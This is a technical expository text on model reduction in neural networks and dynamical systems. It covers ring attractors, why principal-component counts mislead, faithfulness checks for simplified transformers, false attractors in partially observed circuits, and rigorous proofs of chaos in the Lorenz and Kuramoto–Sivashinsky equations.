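The sine-wave model has by far the largest trajectory error, but it oscillates at 1.92 Hz, close to the full network's 1.91 Hz. A lag behind the full network would produce this kind of error without changing the frequency. The model therefore supports claims about the attractor, a single stable oscillation with a known frequency, much better than it supports predictions of the network's state at a given moment.

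The reduction changed the explanation of how the memory network works. Earlier researchers had found a ring of states that changed very slowly, and concluded that the network stores an angle by resting at the corresponding point on the ring. In the reduced model the ring contains only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, and from anywhere between them the network's state drifts slowly towards the stable one. Near the stable point, the state approaches the ring about a hundred times faster than it drifts along the ring. Over a short delay this looks like a ring of resting states, but with enough time the network would lose the angle.

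Marraffa and colleagues propose that all networks trained on short-term memory share this mechanism. They reduced only one such network, so the wider claim rests on a theoretical argument that small changes to the weights destroy a continuous ring of fixed points but not a ring made of a few fixed points and the paths between them.

The reduction of the decision network also made it possible to test an explanation based on the direction of the input. At one weak signal value, the part of the input that acts along the curve pushed the network towards the wrong answer, but it still gave the right one because its state started on the correct side of the border described earlier.

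### Where a fitted surface is valid

These models cover constant inputs, or inputs that change in steps, with a separate model for each step. An extension of the theory allows small bounded noise, but the surface then moves over time. The method also requires knowing at least roughly where a fixed point is.

The one-variable model also depends on the range of starting points. With the signal off, the decision network has three stable fixed points, but the model covers only the region around the one near zero. The analysis used starting points within a distance of 0.5 of the origin, because the network always starts at zero and the noise is small. The model cannot describe starting points that lead to the other two fixed points.

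A fixed point can also disappear as the input changes, and the polynomial expansion built around it then no longer applies. As the relevant signal of the decision network goes from negative to positive, fixed points appear or vanish in pairs at four values, all between about −0.015 and 0.020. Marraffa and colleagues therefore could not fit a single model for the whole range of signals. They argued, from theorems on invariant manifolds and numerically computed rates, that an attracting one-dimensional curve exists throughout the range, so the number of variables stays the same although the equation changes.

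The smoothest surface may also miss some of the motion. *Nonlinear Model Reduction to Fractional and Mixed-Mode Spectral Submanifolds* (2023) extends the theory to less smooth surfaces, which require fractional powers to describe. Reduced models that use only ordinary polynomials can fail to show where a transition from one state to another ends. A small error near the starting state does not rule out this failure, so a model meant to predict transitions should be tested on trajectories that include them.

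### Two variables and infinitely many principal components

Many researchers choose the number of variables by counting how many principal components it takes to capture, say, 95 per cent of the variance. Principal component analysis is the same calculation as the singular value decomposition of activations described earlier. Matteo Carandini and Kenneth Harris's group at University College London exactly solved a network for which this count is very misleading.

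Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, place N neurons at random angles θᵢ on a ring. The weight from neuron j to neuron i is J cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − Δ), and a neuron's firing rate is 1 if its input current xᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight matrix has rank two because the cosine expands into a sum of two products, each a function of θᵢ times a function of θⱼ. Once any part of the initial currents that is not a combination of cos θᵢ and sin θᵢ has decayed, xᵢ = κ₁ cos θᵢ + κ₂ sin θᵢ for any N.

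For infinitely many neurons, with J = π√2 and Δ = π/4, the equations for κ₁ and κ₂ become simple enough to solve by hand. Let r be the distance of the point (κ₁, κ₂) from the origin and α its angle. Then

r′ = 1 − r
α′ = 1/r

From any starting point except the origin, r approaches 1 and the point ends up circling at constant speed. Two numbers determine all the currents xᵢ, so two principal components capture them completely.

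The firing rates, by contrast, cannot be fully captured by any finite number of principal components. Each neuron is on for half of every cycle, and the angle θᵢ determines when. Its firing rate is therefore a square wave, which is a sum of infinitely many sine waves with frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on. Each frequency contributes a pair of principal components, whose variance falls as one over the square of the frequency. From the formula that Schmutz and colleagues derive, the first two components hold 81 per cent of the variance. Reaching 95 per cent takes nine components, and reaching 99 per cent takes 41. The network has no noise or chaos, so the extra components come entirely from converting current to firing rate.

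Three quantities called "dimension" therefore differ in this network. The latent dimension, the number of variables in the reduced equations, is two. The linear dimension of the firing rates, the number of perpendicular directions needed to span them, is infinite. The intrinsic dimension of the motion the network settles into is one, because a single number gives the state's position on a closed loop.

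The rate at which variance falls across principal components does not reveal the latent dimension either. Schmutz and colleagues studied a more general case, in which d latent variables, spread evenly over a sphere, drive neurons with random weights. Each neuron's output is zero below a threshold and, above it, grows as the excess input to the power p. They conjecture, and confirm in simulations with two, three and four latent variables, that the variance of the nth principal component falls as n^(−α), where α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1). Two latent variables with an on-off response (p = 0) and four with a linear response above threshold (p = 1) both give α = 2, so the variances alone do not distinguish these two networks.

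The group then recorded about 19,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. They trained a model that predicts the activity of one set of neurons from another through a small number of latent variables, and compared it with a purely linear version. They counted the latent variables each model needed to reach 95 per cent of the variance it could explain. For responses to moving stripes, the model needed 5.5 on average and the linear version needed 13.9. For natural images, the model needed more than the linear version, 93.9 against 48.0, because the linear version explained less of the activity. Both needed about seven for activity without a stimulus. The researchers caution that more data or a different model might lower the number for natural images.

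Even a correct count of this kind describes only how the neurons' activities relate to one another at a given time or for a given stimulus. Seven variables may be enough to reconstruct the current activity but not to determine what happens next. In the ring network, the two latent variables are enough for both, but this follows from the network's weights, and nobody knows the weights for the mouse.

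Principal components can also give too few variables. Wan and Rosenbaum's second example has the weights −10uvᵀ plus the weak random matrix, where u and v are perpendicular. One principal component, partly aligned with u, holds over 40 per cent of the variance, and no other holds as much as 2 per cent, so a one-variable model looks natural. But leaving out the random part, the activity y along u and the activity z along v obey

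y′ = −y − 10z + input
z′ = −z + input

Most of the variation in y comes from z, although z's own variance is ordinary. Without z, y would vary about as much as the activity in any other direction, but in the simulated network its variance was 100 times larger. Wan and Rosenbaum show that this kind of amplification occurs only when the dominant part of the weights reads from different directions than it writes to, as it does here.

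## Checking whether the discarded part does any work

A count of principal components can suggest too many variables or too few. Comparing the reduced model with the full network is a more direct way to find out whether the discarded part matters. Faithfulness is how closely the two match on a stated set of inputs or interventions. The set has to be stated because a reduced model can be faithful on ordinary text but not on computer code, or faithful only until someone changes an internal variable.

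The table lists four checks, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | What the builder does | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Compares outputs on fresh examples of the kind used for fitting | The discarded part affects the output even here, or the fit is poor |
| New inputs | Compares outputs on kinds of input that played no part in the fitting | These inputs lie outside the reduced model's range, though the full network may handle them well |
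| Interventions | Makes the same internal change in both models and compares what follows | The reduced model reaches its outputs in a different way, so it can't support a claim about mechanism |
| Restoration | Puts discarded pieces back one at a time, where the match has failed | If no single piece repairs the match, several act together or the kept part is itself wrong |

The two-variable example, y′ = 0.1y − yz and z′ = −z + y², shows why the order is useful. With z deleted, the model matches the full system on short runs from small starting values but fails on runs from larger ones. The slaved model, with z = y², ends at the same value as the full system from every nonzero start, so it passes both output comparisons. It fails under intervention because it has no separate z to hold at zero.

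### Nested brackets

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early systematic test comparing familiar and new inputs. The researchers trained three small transformers, from different random starts, on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets. The networks had to close the brackets in the right order, so after an opening round bracket and then an opening square one, the next closing bracket had to be square. There were 20 types of bracket, and at most ten brackets could be open at once. Each network had two layers, each with one attention head (a unit with its own set of attention weights) and one MLP, and represented each token by 32 numbers. The researchers scored the networks on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners.

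The full networks were perfect on sequences that repeated a pattern of opening and closing brackets from training but used different bracket types. They were nearly perfect on patterns that had not occurred in training, and about 75 per cent accurate on a test set with deeper nesting than in training.

Attention compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can see, and gives the most weight to the best matches. In these networks, the first layer appears to work out how many brackets are open at each position. The second layer then uses this depth to find the most recent bracket still open. The researchers simplified the second layer in three ways:

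- They projected the keys and queries onto their first few singular vectors, computed from 1,000 training sequences.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made attention one-hot, so that all the weight went to the best match. This needs no data.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the projected network made the same prediction as the full network on nearly 100 per cent of the familiar structures. On unseen structures the two clearly diverged, although the full network still got almost everything right. Clustering gave the same pattern. Because the familiar test sequences were short, at most 30 tokens, the researchers also tested short unseen structures separately. The two networks still agreed less often on these than on the familiar structures.

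According to an appendix to the paper, there are so many possible bracket structures that a fresh sequence drawn the same way as the training data almost always has an unseen one. Results on such sequences were nearly identical to those on long unseen structures. The projection therefore failed on typical inputs from the same source as the data used to compute it, and the "familiar" test set was unusually easy. A builder who drew fresh test examples at random would have caught this failure with the first check. The sequences with deeper nesting are a better example of a new kind of input.

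The errors show what the projection lost. Matching brackets always have an even number of tokens between them, and one of the leading singular vectors encodes whether the depth is odd or even. The simplified networks kept this distinction but lost some of the finer information about depth, so they tended to pick a bracket two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, a simplified network with eight dimensions failed in some cases where the full network succeeded.

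One-hot attention matched the full network on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the full network sometimes gives the right bracket the most weight but spreads too much of the rest over wrong ones. For example, if the right bracket gets 40 per cent and two brackets of one wrong type get 30 per cent each, the wrong type has more weight in total. One-hot attention removes this error by putting all the weight on the bracket that had the most.

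Each kind of simplification would mislead someone who studied only the reduced model. A proof that the eight-dimensional network mismatches brackets at depth 12 would not show that the full network does, and a proof that the one-hot network closes a deep sequence correctly would not show that the full network does either. Showing that the full network shares a reduced model's failure or success requires a separate argument about the discarded part.

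### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks, which had four layers with four heads each and predicted the next character of a program. The training data were Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They projected the keys and queries of one head at a time. They then counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among characters that the full network predicted correctly.

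Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions tested (p ≤ 0.005). Agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting. The researchers suggest that a small loss in one head matters less in code written by people because the surrounding text, which the bracket networks did not have, also helps to predict the type of bracket.

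The loss varied widely with the type of character. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps to copy what followed it. An average over all characters would largely hide this failure, because most characters don't depend on the head. A builder who makes a claim about copying should therefore report agreement on copied text separately.

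The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. They acknowledge that simplifying a group of heads at once might cause larger errors.

### Measuring how far the inputs have moved

A mathematical bound can replace part of the second check. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study how badly an explainer trained on one kind of input fits a network's activations on another. An explainer rebuilds those activations from a learned set of features, much as the replacement models described earlier do.

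For each kind of input they compute the second-moment matrix M = E[hhᵀ], where h is the activation vector at one layer and E is the average over inputs. The r leading eigenvectors of M are the directions that carry the most activation. Let Π_old be the projection onto these directions for the original inputs, and Π_new the projection for the new ones. The distance between them is Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_old‖, where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The first result is

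Δ ≤ (2/γ_old) ‖M_new − M_old‖

where γ_old is the difference between the rth and the next eigenvalue of M_old, and must be positive. The second result relates Δ to L(Π), the average squared length of the part of the new activations that a projection Π discards:

(γ_new/2) Δ² ≤ L(Π_old) − L(Π_new) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²

Here γ_new is the corresponding difference for M_new, and λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new. Together the results guarantee that if the second moments change little, the old directions lose only slightly more activation than the best r directions would. The explainer's own directions must also be close to Π_old, because any distance from it adds to Δ.

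The guarantee is an average over the new distribution, and checking it requires samples from that distribution. It doesn't cover inputs of a kind nobody has collected yet. It also concerns lost activation, while the builder usually cares about outputs. In the earlier example, the activation has two coordinates, a with variance 100 and b with variance 0.25, and the next layer computes 0.01a + b. If both coordinates have mean zero and new inputs raise the variance of b to 4, the leading direction is still a, so Δ is zero and the old projection is still the best available. But the share of the next layer's variance that it preserves falls from 3.8 to 0.25 per cent.

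Lim and colleagues found a related discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. They measured causal faithfulness by removing the 32 features that the explainer ranked as most important and recording how far the network's score for its output fell. On prompts designed to make models state falsehoods, rotating the features into the new directions cut the distance Δ from 7.63 to zero, but causal faithfulness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting the features after the rotation raised causal faithfulness to 0.96, although Δ rose to 1.59. A small Δ alone is therefore not evidence that an explainer has identified what drives the output.

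### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

In the example with a and b, the low-variance direction matters more because the next layer gives it a larger weight. When the later computation is linear and the directions are uncorrelated, each direction's contribution to the output's variance is its own variance times the square of its output weight. Training can also give a feature high variance for reasons unrelated to its use. Friedman and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent a feature more strongly when it is common in the training data or easy to compute.

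A builder might instead keep whatever can be predicted with the smallest error. Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, argues that this also selects the wrong variables. The setting is a state x made of a system s, which the modeller cares about, and an environment e. The state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian and A is stable, so that disturbances die out. The reduced model keeps one number, y = wᵀx, where w has length 1, and predicts the next y from the current one with the best linear rule. If Σ is the long-run covariance of x, the prediction error is

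R(w) = wᵀΣw − (wᵀAΣw)²/(wᵀΣw)

Liu's theorem states that for some A and some noise, every w that minimises R differs from the system direction and gives more weight to e than to s. Allowing more complicated encoders than wᵀx can only lower the minimum, so it can't make the system direction optimal again. The proof consists of an example:

s(t+1) = 0.05 s(t) − 0.90 e(t) + noise with variance 0.05
e(t+1) = 0.98 e(t) + noise with variance 0.10

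The error is 0.174 for s alone, 0.100 for e alone and 0.074 at the best w, which is about (0.72, 0.69). This w still gives slightly more weight to s, so the example doesn't prove the stated inequality, only the weaker version in the paper's supplement, that the best w is not s alone. A simpler example does prove the stated inequality. If s and e are independent noise with variances 1 and 0.1, R is smallest at e alone.

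Liu's example also reveals a flaw in the measure, which favours quantities that barely vary. The best w is the combination in which s and e nearly cancel, but its current value predicts only 0.2 per cent of the variance of its next value, compared with 92 per cent for s. The first principal component holds 98.5 per cent of the variance, but it doesn't isolate s either, because it mixes s and e about equally, with opposite signs.

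Liu's use of the word "causal" is also open to question. Liu defines causal fidelity as the share of an encoder's sensitivity that goes to s. In the example, though, someone who kept s and discarded e would lose the main influence on the next value of s. The best single number for predicting that value is almost exactly e.

Liu also trained small neural networks as encoders, with five random starts for each of 539 settings. The networks' mean causal fidelity was 0.49, and only 2.5 per cent of the settings exceeded 0.70. That mean is a nearly even split between system and environment, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the encoders track the environment instead of the system. The networks' prediction errors were 99.3 per cent lower than those of the best linear encoders, but a nonlinear encoder can achieve this by producing a nearly constant number unless something keeps its output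 varying.

In a further experiment with recurrent networks, a change that doubled the environment's noise raised error by a median factor of 1.82 in networks trained to predict both variables, but did not affect networks trained to predict only s. By the paper's equations, the error of even a perfect one-step predictor of both variables would rise by a factor of 1.92, so this result is not evidence of a poor representation.

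The theorem shows that minimising prediction error over everything observed can select a different variable from the one the builder wants. It is an existence result for linear systems with Gaussian noise, averaged over their long-run behaviour. Small changes to the example's numbers don't remove the effect, but the theorem doesn't estimate how often it occurs in trained networks.

### Attractors that the full network lacks

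Neuroscientists often can't choose what to discard, because they record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit and the rest are left out. They then fit a recurrent network to the recordings and study its attractors. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated circuits whose attractors they knew.

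Two of their circuits did the same task, adding up an input over time. One was a line attractor, which has a continuous line of resting states and stays wherever the input pushes it. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes the signal to the next, so the memory lasts only as long as the signal takes to travel down the chain. The researchers recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five variables.

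Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well. In each, the slowest-decaying direction decayed more than 64 times as slowly as the next. Earlier work had treated a factor of more than 2 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. By this standard both circuits had one, but the chain did not actually have a line attractor.

A simpler chain shows where the false attractor comes from. Suppose neuron i receives input only from neuron i + 1 and from noise:

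zᵢ′ = −zᵢ + zᵢ₊₁ + noise

If someone records only the first d neurons in the chain, the last of these still receives input from an unrecorded neuron. This missing input is correlated with the recorded neuron's own activity, so the fitted model replaces it with feedback from that neuron to itself. Qian and colleagues prove that as the chain gets longer and d stays fixed, the weight of this feedback approaches 1, the value at which a neuron would hold its activity forever.

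With one recorded neuron in a chain of 100, their formula gives a feedback weight of 0.91, and the fitted neuron's activity decays 11 times as slowly as the real one's. In a chain of 1,000, the weight is 0.97 and the activity decays 36 times as slowly. These figures assume unlimited data, so longer recordings would not shrink the effect.

This error doesn't occur when connections are symmetric, with equal weights in both directions between any two neurons. In that case, the fit never exaggerates the slowest timescale, and it recovers a real line attractor from 5 per cent of the neurons. The error arises in networks whose weight matrices have eigenvectors that are not perpendicular. These include the amplifying network of Wan and Rosenbaum described earlier, and low-rank networks in which the lists m and n have no overlap. Such networks can't sustain activity by themselves, but models fitted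 to them can appear to.

Qian and colleagues found that models fitted to recordings of 5 or 10 per cent of the neurons in a nonlinear network sometimes had stable oscillations that the true network lacked. This happened with four fitting methods. Adding units to the fitted network to stand for the missing neurons did not solve the problem.

One of the four methods had earlier produced an encouraging result in *CORNN* (2023), where a network fitted to 10 per cent of a simulated circuit's neurons reproduced their activity in a new trial with a perturbation. That circuit did have an attractor resembling an oscillation. The two results are compatible because the same method can recover a real attractor in one circuit and produce a false one in another. A good match to the recorded activity doesn't distinguish these cases. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated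 circuits for testing fitted models, also treats such a match as an unreliable sign that a model has the right dynamics.

Choosing the number of variables by variance makes false attractors more likely. Qian and colleagues note that the usual rule, keeping the fewest variables that explain a set share of the variance, would select at most two for their integrating circuits. A model with two variables can't contain a long chain, so it can reproduce a long memory only with a slow direction.

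### Testing interventions

Perturbing the circuit could distinguish between the two explanations. A push along the supposed line of resting states would persist in a line attractor, but in a chain it would vanish once the signal had passed through the remaining stages. Qian and colleagues say it is still unknown how precisely an experimenter would have to target the push.

Researchers can make any internal change to an artificial network, but they need a rule that translates each change in the reduced model into one in the full network. In a common test, the interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, replace chosen internal variables in the first run with their values from the second, and make the corresponding swap in the reduced model. If the reduced model has the right mechanism, its output should still match the network's.

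Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to state how much such tests prove. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. Each test draws one of each and yields a disagreement score Z between 0 and 1. Fidelity is F = 1 − E[Z], where the average runs over both distributions. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured average lies within

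√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true one. An accuracy of ±0.02 with 95 per cent confidence takes 4,612 tests.

This formula isn't valid if researchers watch the results and stop when they like them. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which widens the interval after 4,612 tests to ±0.048. A version that exploits low variance in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions where they expect failures, as long as they reweight the results to match the declared distribution.

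The certificate covers only the average over the declared inputs and interventions. Suppose a reduced model has ten internal variables, and each test swaps each variable with probability p. The model is right when a test swaps fewer than five variables and wrong otherwise. Its fidelity is 99.8 per cent with p = 0.1 and 38 per cent with p = 0.5, so readers can't interpret either figure without knowing p. A model with a certified fidelity of 0.99 can also still fail completely on one test in a hundred. Ruling out every failure requires a bound over all inputs, which sampling can't provide.

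### Restoring the discarded pieces

When a comparison fails, restoration can help to find the cause. The builder starts with the reduced model on inputs where it disagrees with the full network, adds back one discarded piece and measures how much of the difference disappears. Researchers use a similar measure in activation patching, where they copy activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted input. Applied to a reduced model, it is

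recovery = (g_restored − g_reduced)/(g_full − g_reduced)

where g is a chosen output score. A recovery of 1 means that the piece accounts for the whole difference, and 0 means that restoring it alone changes nothing. In a projected transformer, the pieces can be single singular vectors or whole heads. The builder should try the low-variance vectors as well, because the missing information may be in one of them.

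Restoring one piece at a time can miss pieces that affect the output only in combination. If the output depends on the product of two discarded variables, and the reduced model sets both to zero, restoring either one alone recovers nothing. The reverse test, removing one piece at a time from the full network, can miss pieces that substitute for each other. If either of two pieces is enough to produce the output, removing one has no effect, although restoring one recovers everything. Using both tests catches these two cases. Friedman and colleagues' head-by-head experiment on computer code was a removal test, so it could have missed heads that duplicate each other. Testing pairs as well is practical when there are few pieces, since 20 pieces make only 190 pairs.

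The builder must also decide whether to restore a recorded value or the variable itself. In the two-variable example, the full system rests at y = 0.316 and z = 0.1. Adding z back as the constant 0.1 turns the first equation into y′ = 0.1y − 0.1y = 0. A model that starts at y = 0.316 then stays there, so it matches the full system at the resting point. But if y is pushed to 0.4, it stays there too, while in the full system it returns to 0.316. To recover this stability, the builder must restore the equation for z, so that z can respond to y. The error terms in replacement models are constants of the same kind as the restored 0.1.

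## When a proof of chaos in a reduced model carries over

Comparing runs is a poor way to test a claim of chaos, because even a nearly correct model of a chaotic system soon departs from the true trajectory. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that the reduced model is chaotic, but the proof then has to carry over to the full system. It did not carry over for a famous model of heated fluid, but it did for an equation that describes flame fronts. Large random networks also raise the question of whether a chaotic system has to be unpredictable.

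### Lorenz's three equations

When someone heats a layer of fluid from below strongly enough, warm fluid rises, cool fluid sinks, and the layer turns over in parallel rolls. This motion is called convection. A full description gives the velocity and temperature at every point, which amounts to infinitely many variables. Researchers write both as sums of fixed wave patterns, called modes, and follow the strength of each mode. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, kept one mode of the flow and two of the temperature:

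x′ = σ(y − x)
y′ = x(ρ − z) − y
z′ = xy − βz

In PlanetMath's *Lorenz Equations*, x is proportional to the intensity of the convection, y is proportional to the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its ability to conduct heat, ρ is the strength of the heating as a multiple of the level at which convection starts, and β depends on the width of the convection rolls.

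Lorenz used σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28. Two of the resting points, at x = y = ±8.49 and z = 27, represent rolls that turn steadily in opposite directions. Both are unstable once ρ exceeds 24.74. Computed trajectories circle one of them a few times, then the other, in no regular order. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so a small gap between two trajectories grows tenfold roughly every 2.5 units of time.

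For almost forty years the evidence that this attractor is chaotic was numerical. The mathematician Warwick Tucker supplied a proof in 2002. He placed a flat surface across the flow and studied the return map, which takes each point where a trajectory crosses the surface to the point where it next crosses. His program covered the relevant part of the surface with small rectangles and followed each one using interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges that are guaranteed to contain the true numbers. The program established three facts:

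- Trajectories that start in a certain region of the surface always return to it.
- At each point of the region there is a narrow cone of directions that the return map carries into the cone at the next point.
- The return map stretches lengths in these directions.

Nearby trajectories therefore separate while staying within bounds.

Tucker's theorem is about the three Lorenz equations, so applying it to a fluid requires showing that the discarded modes don't matter. According to notes from Caltech, the model is a gross simplification that Lorenz seems to have used mainly as a simple example of irregular motion without randomness. In the model, the plates exert no drag on the fluid, the pattern repeats sideways forever, and the motion is two-dimensional.

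Lorenz's truncation also fails the condition for deleting variables. Let h be height as a fraction of the layer's depth. The flow mode varies with height as sin(πh) and the second temperature mode as sin(2πh). When the flow carries this temperature pattern along, the result contains the product

sin(πh) cos(2πh) = ½ sin(3πh) − ½ sin(πh)

The sin(πh) part becomes the term −xz in the second equation, while the sin(3πh) part belongs to a mode that the model omits. A fluid that starts with only the three kept modes therefore immediately acquires a fourth, unless x or z is zero.

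### Adding the missing modes

Curry and colleagues (1984), in *Order and disorder in two- and three-dimensional Bénard convection*, simulated two-dimensional convection with more and more modes, from Lorenz's three up to enough to resolve the full equations. As they added modes, the chaos first grew stronger, though irregularly, and then dropped abruptly. At high resolution they found no strong chaos, and they concluded that the chaos in the smaller models came from poor resolution.

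Agreement between two truncated models is weak evidence about the full system if both leave out the modes that matter. Finding chaos in both Lorenz's model and a slightly larger one, for example, would not confirm that the full system is chaotic. A modeler has to keep adding modes until the answer stops changing, and even then the evidence is only numerical.

Curry and colleagues also simulated convection in three dimensions. The table gives the heating at which each kind of motion began, as a multiple of the heating needed to start convection.

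| Motion | Two dimensions, σ = 6.8 | Three dimensions, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation with one frequency | 60 | 40 |
| Oscillation with two frequencies | 290 | 50 |
| Chaos | Not found; one frequency again from about 800 | 65 |

The contrast was sharper at σ = 1, where the two-dimensional flow did not seem to oscillate, while the three-dimensional flow was vigorously turbulent from about 70.

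A heated fluid can therefore be chaotic, but Lorenz's model doesn't support this conclusion. The three-dimensional simulation had σ = 10 and an aspect ratio of 1/√2, which appear to match Lorenz's σ and β. His model is already chaotic at ρ = 28, where the simulated fluid had not yet begun to oscillate. The fluid also became chaotic in a different way. It oscillated at one frequency, then at two, and chaos set in at about the point where a third appeared. In Lorenz's model, no stable oscillation replaces the steady rolls when they lose their stability.

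The fluid's chaos depends on three-dimensional motions. These carried little energy, but enough to free the flow from the constraints of two dimensions. Adding more two-dimensional modes would not have produced them, however many were added, because a flow that starts out exactly two-dimensional stays that way. Lorenz's model predicts that the chaos would continue if the fluid were forced to move in only two dimensions, but in simulations with that constraint it disappears.

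The simulations cover only particular values of σ and the heating, so they don't rule out chaos in two dimensions at other values. They also show that a varying input can create chaos. When Curry and colleagues varied the heating of the three-dimensional flow by 10 per cent, at a frequency unrelated to the flow's own two frequencies, the flow became chaotic well below the usual threshold. A proof that a system is not chaotic under constant input therefore doesn't cover varying inputs.

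### Bounding every discarded mode

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes how a flame front or the front of a chemical reaction moves:

u_t = −νu_xxxx − u_xx + 2uu_x

Here u depends on position x and time t, each subscript stands for a derivative, and the positive constant ν sets the strength of the damping. The proofs below concern solutions that repeat every 2π and are odd, meaning that u(−x) = −u(x). Such a solution is a sum of sine waves sin(kx) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With suitable scaling, their amplitudes a_k obey

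a_k′ = k²(1 − νk²)a_k − k Σ aₙa_{k−n} + 2k Σ aₙa_{n+k}

where the first sum runs from n = 1 to k − 1 and the second over all n. The first term gives the rate at which each wave would grow or decay by itself. For ν = 0.1212 this rate is 0.88 for the first wave and 2.06 for the second. All the others decay, at rates of 0.82 for the third, 15 for the fourth and about 1,100 for the tenth. The sums keep feeding the short waves, but the damping grows so fast with k that it eventually wins.

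In *Rigorous Numerics for Partial Differential Equations*, Zgliczyński and Mischaikow turned this fact into a seven-step method for proving statements about the full equation from a small truncation.

1. Keep the first m amplitudes, and choose a bounded region for them.
2. Choose an interval for every discarded amplitude. The first few get individual intervals, and a single formula, ±C/k^s, covers the infinitely many that remain.
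3. Check that these intervals maintain themselves. Whenever a discarded amplitude reaches the top of its interval, it must be decreasing, and at the bottom it must be increasing, whatever values the other amplitudes take within their bounds. The discarded amplitudes then can't escape while the kept ones stay in their region.
4. In the equations for the kept amplitudes, replace each discarded amplitude by its interval. This gives a reduced model with an error term whose value is unknown but whose maximum size is known.
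5. Inside the region, find a block with the property that trajectories cross its boundary strictly inwards or strictly outwards at every point, for every permitted value of the error.
6. From the pattern of inward and outward faces, compute the Conley index, a topological quantity. For certain values of the index, the block must contain a resting point.
7. Show that the index has a suitable value in every larger truncation too. Each of these then has a resting point within the bounds. The bounds are tight enough that some sequence of these points converges, and its limit is a resting point of the full equation.

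Zgliczyński and Mischaikow call bounds that pass this kind of check self-consistent.

A one-variable example shows why the error term does not invalidate the proof. Suppose v′ = 2v + E, where E is an unknown continuous function of v that never exceeds 0.1 in size. At v = 0.06 the rate v′ is at least 0.02, and at v = −0.06 it is at most −0.02. The rate must therefore be zero somewhere in between, so a resting point exists, though its exact position is unknown. The Conley index extends this reasoning to many variables.

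For ν = 0.1, Zgliczyński and Mischaikow gave a sum of 28 sine waves and proved that a true resting solution lies within 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ of it at every point. The proof requires only checking inequalities, not following trajectories. It doesn't establish whether the solution is stable or the only resting solution nearby. They also tested the method on resting solutions that other researchers had found with a 12-mode truncation. They confirmed one on each stable branch, but their search missed a few of the unstable branches.

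Mathematicians already knew that the long-run behaviour of this equation can be reduced exactly to a finite system, because all its solutions approach a finite-dimensional invariant manifold. But the known estimates of the manifold's dimension are too large to be practical. Zgliczyński and Mischaikow avoid this problem by bounding the discarded part only in the region where the behaviour of interest occurs.

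### A proof of chaos for the full equation

Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2018), in *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line*, used such bounds to prove that the equation has chaotic solutions at ν = 0.1212. Their theorem concerns two solutions that repeat in time, u¹ and u². For any endless sequence of 1s and 2s, the equation has a solution that passes close to u¹ and u² in that order. This property, known as symbolic dynamics, means that even a complete list of past visits does not determine the next one. If the sequence repeats, the solution can repeat too.

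Wilczak and Zgliczyński first truncated the equation to 14 amplitudes, because more did not noticeably change the simulated behaviour. They used this truncation to locate approximations to u¹ and u² and to trajectories that lead from each to the other. They returned to the full equation for the proof. Their program stored 15 amplitudes as intervals and bounded the rest by S(2/3)^k, where S is a number that the program updates.

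Proving chaos requires following solutions through time, which the earlier proof of resting points did not. The program moves a set of solutions forward in short steps. For each step, it picks a rough box that should contain all the solutions throughout the step, and checks that the discarded amplitudes move inwards at the edges of the box. If they don't, it enlarges the bound on them. If the kept amplitudes might leave the box, it shortens the step. It then computes a tighter box for the end of the step.

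The argument for chaos uses 24 small sets placed across the flow. Two surround points on the two repeating solutions, one each, and eleven lie along each of the two connecting paths. The program verified 26 covering relations between the sets. One set covers another if the flow stretches it across the other and past both ends in one direction, while keeping it inside in every other direction. If each set in a chain covers the next, some solution passes through all of them in order, and if the chain closes into a loop, some solution repeats. The set around u¹ covers itself and the first set on the path to u², and the set around u² covers itself and the first set on the path back. So for any sequence of staying near one repeating solution and switching to the other, some solution follows that sequence.

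These relations hold despite the uncertainty about the discarded modes because the stretched set overshoots both ends by more than the total possible error. The margins were modest. Near u¹, deviations in the unstable direction grow by a factor of only about 1.77 each time the solution returns, so Wilczak and Zgliczyński followed the flow for longer between sets to allow more stretching.

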